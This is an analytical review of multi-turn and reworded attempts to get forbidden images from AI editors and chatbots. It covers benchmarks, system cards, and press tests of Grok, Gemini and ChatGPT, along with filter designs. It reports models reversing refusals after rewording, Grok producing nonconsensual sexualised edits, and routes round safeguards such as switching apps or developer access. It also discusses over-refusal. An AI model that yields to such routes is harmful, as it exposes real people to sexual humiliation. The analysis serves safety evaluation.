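In their abstract, Lee and colleagues report elevated safety violations in multi-turn settings across current models. However, only four of the ten models produced harmful pictures more often over four turns than with single edits. The other six produced them less often, and most of these decreases are much larger than the increases. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that open models behave differently and mostly limit the claim to the two commercial models.

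Even for those two, the rise over single edits is doubtful. The observed gap is 2.3 points, and with about 800 targets, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points between two such rates. The rise also depends on the judge. With GPT-5 Nano as judge, both models did very slightly better over four turns than on single edits. Human ratings moved slightly the other way, from 0.97 to 1.03 for GPT-5 and from 1.67 to 1.77 for Gemini on a scale from 0 to 3.

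The claim holds up better when four-turn requests are compared with direct ones. Gemini's rate is 9.9 points higher over four turns and GPT-5's is 4.9 points higher, and all three judges found an increase for both models. Gemini's increase is too large to put down to chance, while GPT-5's is only just outside the margin. This is also the more natural comparison for someone wondering whether to ask for a forbidden picture outright or in stages, because a single edit already splits the request between the picture and the instruction. For these two models, most or about half of the extra risk seems to arise at that first split, and the benchmark detects little further increase from the additional turns.

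Since the open models never refused, safeguards that weaken or hold over several turns can't explain their results. UniLiP's rate still rose by 10.5 points, so something else about the four-turn task must have made the forbidden picture easier for it to produce, perhaps the smaller steps or the fact that it was editing its own work. The same thing could account for a 2.3-point rise in a commercial system.

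Each of these rates combines the benchmark's seven categories of picture, one of which is sexual content. Lee and colleagues found that models resisted sexual requests comparatively well and did worst on violence between people, so the four-turn rate for sexual pictures is probably below the average. For the commercial models it is probably not close to zero, because their four-turn rates varied little across categories, with a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean.

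### When the editor fails without refusing

OmniGen2's rate fell from 44.9% to 17.4%, although it has no filter and refused no requests. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often don't understand the more complicated tasks and produce arbitrary pictures, which tend to be harmless. If so, OmniGen2 looks safer over four turns because it edits poorly, and a better version, also without safeguards, would look more dangerous.

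The risk ratings help to distinguish refusing a request from trying and failing to fulfil it. OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures about half as often as GPT-5 over four turns, yet its average risk rating was higher, at 1.29 compared with 0.97, because a refusal scores 0 and a harmless picture scores 1. For GPT-5's average to fall below 1 when nearly a third of its results were harmful, it must have refused at least a quarter of the sequences. This suggests that GPT-5 often refused, while OmniGen2 failed to produce the harmful pictures requested.

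In longer sequences, the picture itself also degrades. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, attribute this to how developers train editors. The model trains on clean source images, but in use, from the second turn on, it has to edit its own output, and it copies and enlarges the small errors there. When the researchers repeatedly told a model to leave a picture unchanged, the picture still drifted a little further from the original each time.

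The benchmark used to measure the damage has 100 harmless editing sessions, each with ten instructions. Six change a particular object or detail, and four change the whole picture, such as its style or lighting. GPT-4o judged every turn. A session counts as successful up to a given turn only if every edit so far followed the instruction and kept the rest of the picture consistent. It counts as collapsed once two turns in a row are visibly degraded.

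| Editor | Successful through turn 3 | Through turn 5 | Through turn 10 | Collapsed by turn 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-Image-1 | 82% | 48% | 1% | 69% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98% | 43% | 3% | 55% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 92% | 52% | 12% | 25% |
| Nano Banana | 67% | 66% | 56% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, for Gemini's picture tasks. The model's pictures never collapsed, and it lost most of its points on edits to the whole picture, which came mainly in the early turns.

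Collapse probably had little effect on UniSAFE, because a four-turn sequence includes only three edits and almost none of these editors had collapsed by then. It would matter a great deal in a longer test. If someone tried to reach a forbidden picture in ten steps with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the attempt would usually fail because the editor collapsed, as it did in 97 of the 100 harmless sessions. A low harmful-output rate at that point would be almost no evidence of safety. Researchers can correct for this by also running harmless sequences of similar difficulty to measure how often the editor can complete them.

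Degradation is also a less reliable accidental safeguard with newer editors. GPT-Image-2 completed 96 of the 100 sessions. Zhao and colleagues developed a training method that raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's success over ten turns from 3% to 44% and cut its collapse rate from 55% to 2%. A request spread over many steps is now much more likely to end in a usable picture, although these improvements don't change what a model will agree to do. A user who sees the picture deteriorating can often return to the original and combine several changes in one instruction.

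### Harmful requests in text conversations

Text tests avoid the problem of damaged pictures, and some show that spreading out a request has a much larger effect. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave language models the same harmful goal either in one request or over a conversation. Another language model played the user, following a plan of about four steps and writing each message in response to the tested model's replies. Across 132 harmful scenarios, the harm score rose from the single request to the conversation for all three of these models: from 9.85% to 86.36% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3 4B, and from zero to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

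For GPT-5-mini, that corresponds to 19 of the 132 scenarios, compared with none when everything was asked in a single request. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends partly on how the scenarios were selected. Guo and colleagues kept a scenario only if it naturally divided into at least three stages of work, and they rewrote more than half of the harmful scenarios, often to meet such criteria. Someone who asks for a large project in one message may also get a worse answer for reasons unrelated to safety. A conversation can reach the harmful goal without the model ever refusing, so the increase measures harm the model failed to catch rather than refusals that were reversed.

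*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a user who has met resistance. It tests how 14 models respond when the user follows up on one of 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. The 5,970 conversations averaged four responses each. In some, the user explained the purpose, while in others the user only objected, reworded the request or made filler remarks such as "I see". The researchers scored each response for harm and checked it against a list of the information the user legitimately needed.

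The models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of that information at first, and 37.0% to 75.2% by the end of conversations in which the user clarified. Conversations with clarification gained 24 to 51 points, while those without it gained only 5 to 20, so the extra chances a longer conversation gives a model to cover the list aren't the main reason for the increase. When users objected or reworded without adding information, responses were less useful than the model's average. Users with a harmless purpose seem to do far better by stating it than by insisting.

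The same clarifications also made harmful answers more common, by amounts that varied widely between models. The share of conversations with at least one harmful response rose from 7.9% after one response to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B, although the two models started at similar rates. It rose from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 51.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the increase is again due to conversation length, because Zheng and colleagues scored each conversation by its worst response. But for most models, the average harm score rose considerably less when the user gave no clarification.

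A model's first refusal is some evidence about how safe the rest of the conversation will be, though the gap between Claude Haiku and Qwen3-Next shows that it can be badly misleading when comparing models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a firm refusal at the start gives no lasting safety advantage, since conversations ended with similar harm scores whether the first response was useless, partly useful or mostly useful. This slightly overstates their result, because a response can be useful without being harmful. When they used the first response's harm score instead, in a statistical model of the whole sample, a safer first response predicted a safer conversation.

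Extra steps don't always reduce refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often AI agents, which are models that use software tools, refuse harmful tasks. Eight models faced the tasks both in a single exchange and over many steps. The two refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points, with four models refusing more often over many steps and four refusing less. The two evaluations differed in several ways, and the researchers say this was not a controlled comparison. The extra steps in a long agent task also come from the agent's own work, and nobody is explaining, objecting or dividing up the request. This may be why the number of steps made no consistent difference.

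Models may also be getting harder to sway. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examines 60 language models in nine kinds of awkward situation where a user pushes them, and finds that newer models hold their position more often than older ones. Only some of those situations call for a refusal, but the trend is a reason not to assume that Llama 3.1 8B's 86% holds for current products.

### Scripted and adaptive tests

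UniSAFE's sequences are scripted. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all four instructions in advance and human experts reviewed them, so every model gets the same instructions however it responds. This makes models easy to compare, but a sequence can produce a forbidden picture without any refusal, in which case the system has failed to detect the harm rather than reversed a refusal. If the system does refuse at the second turn, the script has no other wording for that edit, and the third instruction refers to a picture that doesn't exist.

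Suppose a system produces forbidden pictures in 30 of 100 scripted sequences, refuses 40 and returns harmless pictures in the remaining 30. Its harmful-output rate is 30%, regardless of how many of the 40 refusals it would reverse if users tried again.

An adaptive test can distinguish these cases because the tester waits for a refusal before deciding what to send next, as people do outside a laboratory. To measure reversal, the tester must also check the final output against the original request, so that a milder substitute doesn't count as a success.

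The two text benchmarks are only partly adaptive. Guo and colleagues' simulated user builds on the model's replies but follows a plan that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of the user's moves in advance and let a language model fit the wording to the conversation. Their simulated user may therefore object to a response that a real user would have accepted, or answer a clear request for context with "I see". Their results measure the average effect of different kinds of follow-up, but not the share of refusals that a sensible user could reverse.

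Adaptive tests have a weakness too, because different systems receive different requests and a more skilled or stubborn tester will get more reversals from the same system. Fixing the number of attempts and resending some refused requests unchanged as a control would help.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the effect of a refusal with tighter control. It sends each of 60 requests, word for word, in four settings: on its own, after the model has refused a larger version, after the model has answered a warm-up question, and after the model has refused something unrelated. Each model gets every request ten times in each setting to account for randomness in its responses. Because the wording of the final request never changes, any consistent difference in the responses must come from the earlier conversation. The design doesn't measure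 reversal, since the final request is smaller than the refused one. But an image-editing test could adapt it by replacing the smaller request with a revised request for the same picture, and sending that revision both after the refusal and in a new conversation. The difference would show whether an earlier refusal makes the system more or less cautious about the next attempt.

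## Tests of released products

When a person edits a photograph in ChatGPT or Gemini, the result can depend on the chat model, the filters, any hidden rewriting of the request and the rules for accounts. Researchers who use a company's developer service may miss some of these. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's website refused the kind of portrait edit that Datta and colleagues had often obtained through the company's developer service.

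Journalists and auditors can avoid this problem by using the product as a customer would. Williams did this in January and noticed that Grok was refusing some requests while still fulfilling others. But people who type requests by hand usually send only a few, and they often can't tell which part of the system refused. Short tests also rarely trigger a suspension, so they leave the account rules mostly untested.

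Developers can send thousands of prompts and see which layer stopped each one. They also choose the prompts and decide which results to publish.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged each resulting image ten times, and the consensus determined whether it broke policy. OpenAI then checked which of the forbidden images its filters would have caught. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

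| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by the image filter | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of forbidden images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

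The counts for the standard mode show roughly how much rewording could achieve. Suppose users found wording that got all 685 requests past the prompt filter without changing the pictures. The image filter would still catch 598, so the number of forbidden pictures shown would rise from 27 to 87, or 2.8% of all images. The increase would be larger if the new wording also led the model to draw more forbidden pictures, as it might. Even so, most of the protection in this test didn't depend on recognising a forbidden request from its words.

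In thinking mode, the model drew forbidden pictures less than a third as often as in standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn forbidden requests into permitted ones. Yet forbidden pictures that both filters missed made up almost the same share of all images in the two modes, because the filters missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode. They may have missed more in thinking mode because the model had already dealt with the obvious cases.

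The thinking-mode test has more images because OpenAI ran the same prompts again after the first run produced too few forbidden images to measure the filters well. The rerun could have shown what happens when a user repeats a request, but OpenAI combined the runs. If the 58 forbidden images that the filters missed came from 58 different prompts, 1.9% of the prompts produced such an image at least once, about twice the rate per attempt. The share would be lower if some prompts produced more than one.

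In the card for Images 2.5, published in September, OpenAI reports that Sunburst, one of the two new models, showed the user a forbidden picture 0.52% of the time on prompts meant to produce sexual images. The rate was 1.04% for Flare, the other new model, and 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used, but these percentages and the others in the same category fit a set of 193, in which case the three rates stand for one, two and four pictures. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3% on prompts like these, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant.

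Percentages from different cards can't be compared to show a trend either. In April, OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 implied that 0.9% of its test prompts would lead to a forbidden picture reaching the user. In September, when Images 2.0 was the baseline for the new models, the figure was 1.64%. The prompts, the grading or the filters must have changed in between.

EURweb reports that newer image models from Google and OpenAI failed adversarial tests by the security company White Circle more often than their predecessors did. The failure rate was 9.5% for Google's older model and 20.7% for its newer one, and 3.3% and 7.8% for OpenAI's.

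### What the cards leave out

Both image cards report scores for single requests. Neither includes a test in which a user revises a refused request or reaches a forbidden picture through several edits. They also don't report over-refusal, although OpenAI measured it for GPT-4o's image generation in 2025. A stricter filter would therefore improve the published scores even if it blocked many more legitimate requests.

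OpenAI reports multi-turn tests for some of its general models. Its October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a separate section on multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to defeat a model's safeguards over several messages. The card for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out less than three weeks later. It has a section on jailbreaks but no separate one on multi-turn attempts, though some of the jailbreak tests may use several turns.

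Tests for general models have also changed because the older ones became too easy. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that recent models handled its standard set of forbidden requests almost perfectly, so the results no longer revealed small changes in safety. It therefore added a harder set of conversations that resemble real use. A similar set for image editing that kept the refusals and follow-up requests would come much closer to measuring reversals than the current image tests.

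Such a test would also fit how OpenAI now presents its image products. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertises more control over "editing rounds" and states that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for Images 2.6, so the September figures describe the previous version.

Refusals can also change between versions of general models. According to the November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in the newsletter thezvi (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A revision that works on one version may fail on the next, or the other way round.

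### Religious clothing in four chatbots

On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a small test of how chatbots edit religious clothing. A French member of parliament had posted on X a picture of a Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and bare her arms. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), the Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab.

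ChatGPT and Grok made the edit. Gemini refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings from pictures of people without their consent. When Bhuiyan revised the request, Gemini produced a picture of the same woman with her hair uncovered.

The fourth chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, can't edit images. It said it wouldn't remove a hijab even if it could. That answer isn't evidence of how an image editor would behave, because Datta and colleagues found that models can decline to judge a face in words and still make an edit that expresses the same judgement.

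The Guardian also asked both products to remove a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. ChatGPT removed both. Gemini removed the habit, but 24tv.ua reports that it first refused to remove the turban and then complied when the reporters recast the request in the same way. Gemini therefore reversed both of its refusals. The refusals are hard to explain by a consistent rule, because the reasons Gemini had given, consent and the difficulty of guessing what lies under a covering, would apply equally to the nun.

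It is unclear whether these reversals were failures. Gemini's stated concern was a real person's consent, but nobody in the pictures was real. If Google's policy permits the edit for an invented person, the first answer was an over-refusal. The same edit to a photograph of a real woman could expose her to harassment or violate her religious practice, even if the policy allows it. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, told the Guardian that removing a hijab may not clearly break a platform's rules but is still harmful. Google and the other three companies declined to comment.

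The new wording may not have caused the reversals, either. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* reports a similar test by journalists in which Gemini complied with a request to remove a hijab. The journalists may have used a different picture or version of Gemini, but their result makes it plausible that Gemini sometimes grants the direct request. If it does so half the time, resending both refused requests unchanged would have succeeded both times in one case out of four. The accounts of the Guardian's test don't mention anyone resending a request unchanged.

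A user might also get this edit without trying to bypass a refusal. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter in Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two of them returned pictures showing hair in place of the hijab. The letter is a brief account of the researcher's own experiment, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain, but it suggests that image models may leave out a hijab when they redraw a person, much as they add details the user never requested. A filter that checks only for requests to remove religious clothing would miss these cases.

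### A refusal that comes with an offer

The Guardian also asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a dress from an AI-generated picture of a woman, and both refused. ChatGPT explained that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. It later acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair can also violate her privacy or religious practice, which suggests that its first explanation addressed only nudity and left out other reasons a person might object to an edit.

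Grok refused to remove the woman's dress but offered a less sexually explicit edit, such as putting her in underwear or a different outfit, or revealing part of her body.

An offer like this can help a legitimate user. Someone designing a clothing catalogue with invented models may have asked for the dress to be removed because another garment was going to replace it. A plain error message would not tell this user what was wrong, whereas the offer of a different outfit identifies the problem and suggests a request that will probably work. If the user accepts, they get what they needed, though the refusal has not been reversed because the result differs from what the system refused.

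Someone who wants a sexual picture learns more from the same reply, because the proposed milder edit indicates that Grok may allow underwear or partial nudity. The user then knows roughly where the limit lies and can start just below it, without several failed attempts first. A user who accepts the milder edit could also use the result as the starting point for a more sexual request, although the accounts of the test don't describe anyone doing this.

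Of Grok's three suggestions, a different outfit would satisfy the catalogue designer and reveal almost nothing about how much nudity Grok permits, while underwear and partial exposure keep the conversation close to the limit. A system could reduce the problem by offering alternatives that serve a likely legitimate purpose and leaving out those that merely approach the forbidden result. This would sometimes disappoint users with an acceptable reason for wanting the more revealing version, but they could still explain that reason.

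Grok offered to make the edit but might not have done so. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes promise things they don't deliver, and a filter could have blocked the finished picture. Grok might also have responded differently to a photograph of a real person, since xAI has announced limits on editing real people into revealing clothing.

OpenAI's thinking mode handles the same problem by making a permitted picture straight away. The user gets something usable without another turn, but may not realise that the system has changed the request. This seems less common for sexual content. In OpenAI's September test, Sunburst produced a permitted picture for 77.0% of all adversarial prompts, but for only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The filters blocked nearly all the rest of the sexual prompts. Users whose prompts were blocked would probably have to revise them without a picture showing what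 the system accepts.

### The same request by another route

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the product used to access it. For *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated content, tested 16 image models through consumer apps and developer services. ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused to produce identity documents showing children in their apps, but fulfilled the same requests through developer access.

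When an app refuses a request and the company's developer service then fulfills it, this isn't a reversal in the usual sense, because the two services have different checks. Still, someone with access to both can get the forbidden result, so testing only the app would make the company's safeguards look stronger than they are. Testing only through developer access may instead find failures that an ordinary customer wouldn't encounter.

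AI or Not also reports that all 16 models produced false documents when the testers presented the request differently, including some that had refused a direct request. Those refusals would count as reversed if the document produced was substantially the same as the one refused. But the company doesn't say how many models refused at first or how many attempts each needed, so a reversal rate can't be calculated from its results.

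The testers obtained a document in 69 of 75 attempts, or 92%, but the headline gives this figure as 92% of models. They averaged fewer than five attempts per model, spread over documents from 17 countries and two ways of reaching the products. AI or Not has a commercial interest in showing that fake documents are easy to make. Its press release is better evidence that apps and developer services differ than of how much they differ.

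### Repetition, conversations and small numbers

OpenAI's thinking-mode evaluation is the only test described in detail here that clearly repeated the original prompts, but its combined results don't show what happened to each one. The Guardian's reporters changed their request after Gemini refused, so their test has no repeat of the original request for comparison.

None of the accounts states whether the reporters made the second attempt in a new conversation or in the same one, where the earlier refusal could have affected Gemini's answer. Someone trying to reproduce the Guardian's result would need to know this, as well as the date of the test and the version of Gemini.

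OpenAI's 3,112 images in standard mode are enough to measure how often difficult prompts lead to forbidden pictures, but the company reports no second attempts after a refusal in that test. The Guardian did make second attempts, and Gemini complied in both of the reported cases. Two cases are too few to estimate the reversal rate precisely, because two successes out of two are compatible with any true rate from about 16% upwards.

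## What happened when safeguards were tightened

X restricted Grok's image editing twice in January 2026. Each restriction covered only some of the ways to reach the editor, so a user refused in one place could try the same request in another.

### What each change covered

The first restriction began on 9 January, when Grok started telling users who asked it for a picture on X that they needed a paid subscription. X had previously offered image generation and editing for free, with daily limits. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still generated pictures without a subscription. According to TechSpot (2026), the restriction on X only affected free users when they replied publicly to Grok, and they could still edit images on the desktop site and in X's mobile app.

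A demand for payment isn't strictly a refusal, because it doesn't depend on what the picture would show. Subscribers could still get forbidden edits, and free users couldn't tell from the demand whether their edit was forbidden.

In the middle of the month, X's safety account announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop all users from generating pictures of real people in swimwear, underwear and similar clothing wherever doing so is illegal.

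| | Public requests to the Grok account | Grok's tools inside X | Separate Grok app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Subscribers only | No change | No change |
| Mid-January | No revealing edits of real people; other images for subscribers only | Block only where such pictures are illegal | Not named in the announcement |

The UK was one of the places with a location block. According to TechSpot's summary of The Verge's tests, The Verge could still use Grok there to undress and sexualise pictures of real women through X's apps or websites, using free accounts. Rewording was often enough, so some of these successes were probably reversals of refusals. However, TechSpot does not report the number of attempts, and Grok might have granted the original wording on a second try.

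The Verge also obtained pictures of men in swimwear, although X's announced rule applied to "real people", including men. But The Verge got edits of women too, so these tests don't show whether Grok edited men more readily.

### Requests that announced the lack of consent

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes two rounds of tests that Reuters reporters ran on Grok after X announced the restrictions. The reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

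In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told Grok that the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests, or 67%.

The fall from 82% to 67% may not mean much. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and the requests may have differed between rounds. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' questions about whether they had changed anything in between.

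The details the reporters added clarified their requests and gave Grok more reason to refuse. Reuters didn't report testing the same requests without the warnings, so the warnings may have prevented some edits, but they clearly didn't prevent most of them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request, which suggests that the requests were easy enough to recognise as ones to refuse.

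Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it sent a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. The other failures included no response, generic errors and pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Reuters could not always tell why Grok had failed. A filter may have caused some of the errors, but a user who sees only an error has good reason to try again.

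After Grok complied with one reporter's request, the reporter made a more degrading one, and Grok complied again. The reporter escalated without first being refused, as users did in most of the New Year requests. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its success rates don't apply to such requests.

### Changing the product instead of the wording

Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in the large numbers it had before, but the Grok chatbot still made them on request. X's restriction seems to have worked fairly well where X applied it. However, a user whom the public account refused could take the same request to the chatbot, which might accept it without rewording.

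Suppose the public account refuses 99 of 100 forbidden requests and the chatbot refuses 20. Someone who knows about both can get at least 80 of the 100 pictures, so they face a refusal rate of 20% or less. Testing only the public account would suggest a rate of 99%, and averaging the two would suggest about 60%. The least protected product determines how much protection there is against someone willing to switch. Switching also limits what a log can show, since the public account's log would contain the refusal but not the later request to the chatbot.

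The restriction on public posts could still have reduced harm, because other people can't see and copy requests made to a private chatbot. Users can still share its pictures elsewhere, however, and private activity is harder for researchers to measure.

### Moving to another site

No known study follows users who left Grok after January. The closest evidence is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which studies two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

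Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and counted weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They wanted to compare sections for sexual deepfakes with what would have happened without the shock, which nobody can observe. They estimated it with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other pornographic sections on the same site:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

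Here $Y_{jt}$ is the activity in comparison section $j$ in week $t$. The method sets the weights $w_j$ so that the mixture follows the deepfake section closely before the shock. Any gap afterwards is the estimated effect.

To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. They ranked the sections by how much worse the fit became after the shock. A section's p-value is its rank divided by the number of sections ranked.

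| Activity | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4chan request board: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
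| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The 4chan result is statistically weak because, with only ten sections to rank, the p-value could not have fallen below 0.100 however large the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still mark it as significant because their rule accepts the lowest attainable value. Four of the other results are stronger, and chance is unlikely to have put five of seven in first place, so something probably did increase activity in these sections.

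The cause is much less certain. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April. Better AI tools could also have increased posting in the AI sections without affecting the comparison sections. On Website B, posts and new contributors rose in the AI-generated category, but posts in the fakes category did not rise detectably. The researchers did not trace anyone from MrDeepfakes to the other sites, so the results are compatible with displacement but don't demonstrate it.

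A law and the closure of a dedicated site may also affect people differently from a stricter filter on a general chatbot. The study is stronger evidence that the pressure failed to suppress the activity on these three sites than of where Grok users would go after a refusal.

### Asking people instead of models

*From Celebrities to Anyone* studies 4chan's request board, where people ask other people to make the pictures, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Its data begin about two weeks after X's second restriction, with nothing earlier for comparison, so the paper can't show whether Grok users moved to the board.

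The researchers found 16,876 requests for sexual images of particular people, about three-quarters of whom were not celebrities. They matched 22.6% of the requests to a sexual image of the same person in the same thread. The true share is probably higher because the face-matching software misses unclear faces. However, it could also have matched a few images posted for some other reason.

Some people who fulfil these requests accept only certain kinds of target, and some favour requesters who reveal the target's name and their relationship to her. More specific requests can therefore succeed more often on the board even if they are no more sexually explicit, and the extra details put the person pictured in more danger.

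The pictures still come mostly from AI models. The researchers attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. Anyone can download these models and run them without a company's filters. Among 61 especially active providers, 17 also gave others technical advice, and a requester who learns to run a model no longer needs to persuade a chatbot or a person.

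### Checking the words and checking the picture

A phrase filter works best against repeated or copied requests, such as the near-identical ones that CIR found on X. It is weak against rewording, and it blocks innocent uses of a forbidden word, as Riccio and colleagues found with museum visitors. More advanced input filters are designed to assess a prompt's meaning, but they still run before there is an image to check.

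An output check handles rewording better because it applies to the picture however the user obtained it. It also helps catch a forbidden result reached in several steps, if the result is recognisable on its own. The image filter alone caught most of the forbidden pictures in OpenAI's standard-mode test. But a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and any forbidden pictures the filter misses give a persistent user a reason to repeat the request.

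In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared how such filters affected legitimate users. They generated pictures from three collections of prompts, had GPT-4o label each picture safe or unsafe, and calculated each method's false-positive rate, the share of safe pictures it rejected. I2P and SneakyPrompt consist of prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, while OVERT consists mostly of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

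| Method | What it does | I2P | SneakyPrompt | OVERT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LatentGuard | Checks the prompt | 29.3% | 24.7% | 16.8% |
| GuardT2I | Checks the prompt | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| LLaVAGuard | Checks the picture | 16.9% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| ImageGuard | Checks the picture | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| SafeEditor | Edits the picture | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The differences between two filters of the same type are larger than any consistent difference between checking prompts and checking pictures. A low rate alone doesn't make a filter good, because a filter that never blocked anything would have a rate of zero.

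The comparison favours SafeEditor, the researchers' own method. It edits a picture up to three times and counts as rejecting it only if it still classifies the result as unsafe. If it needlessly altered a harmless picture, that would not count as a false positive, though it might annoy the user. SafeEditor was also trained on safety judgements from GPT-4o, the same model that labelled the test.

### Using the conversation and the account

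Reviewing past requests is the natural way to counter gradual escalation. By checking the whole conversation, the company can compare the latest picture with the original photograph and detect several small edits that lead towards a forbidden result. By checking the account's history, it can also catch someone who opens a new conversation after each refusal. To catch a user who moves from X to the Grok app, it would have to combine records from both.

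This case rests mainly on reasoning about how the systems work. Lee and colleagues' four-turn tests, for example, did not measure whether a history check would help. It is also hard to find published measurements of how many reversals account rules prevent or how many innocent people they affect.

Tighter safeguards could have considerable drawbacks. In Zheng and colleagues' text conversations, people with a harmless purpose got much more useful answers once they explained it. An account rule that treats every follow-up to a refusal as suspicious would penalise these people. Longer histories also require a company to keep more private material. Tracking requests by the person pictured would catch a group of users who each make one request about the same person, but it might require the company to recognise faces, including those of people who never used the product.

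### Helping within limits

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safe completion, a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5 to give as much help as policy allows. The model first learns to reason about the written policy. Further training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by suggesting a safer approach.

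This shifts the basis for the decision from the user's apparent intention to what the answer contains. Inventing a purpose should then help a malicious user less, because the claim doesn't make dangerous instructions safer. An honest user may not need to revise the request if the first answer contains the permitted part. The researchers report that GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was substantially more helpful.

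The evidence concerns text, where a model can explain a general principle and leave out the dangerous details. A model has less room for a partial answer when the request is for a nonconsensual sexual edit of a real person's picture. A slightly less revealing picture may still humiliate the person, and the user can learn from it where the limit lies, as Grok's offer to the Guardian showed. A useful safe completion might explain the consent rule or offer to edit the background.

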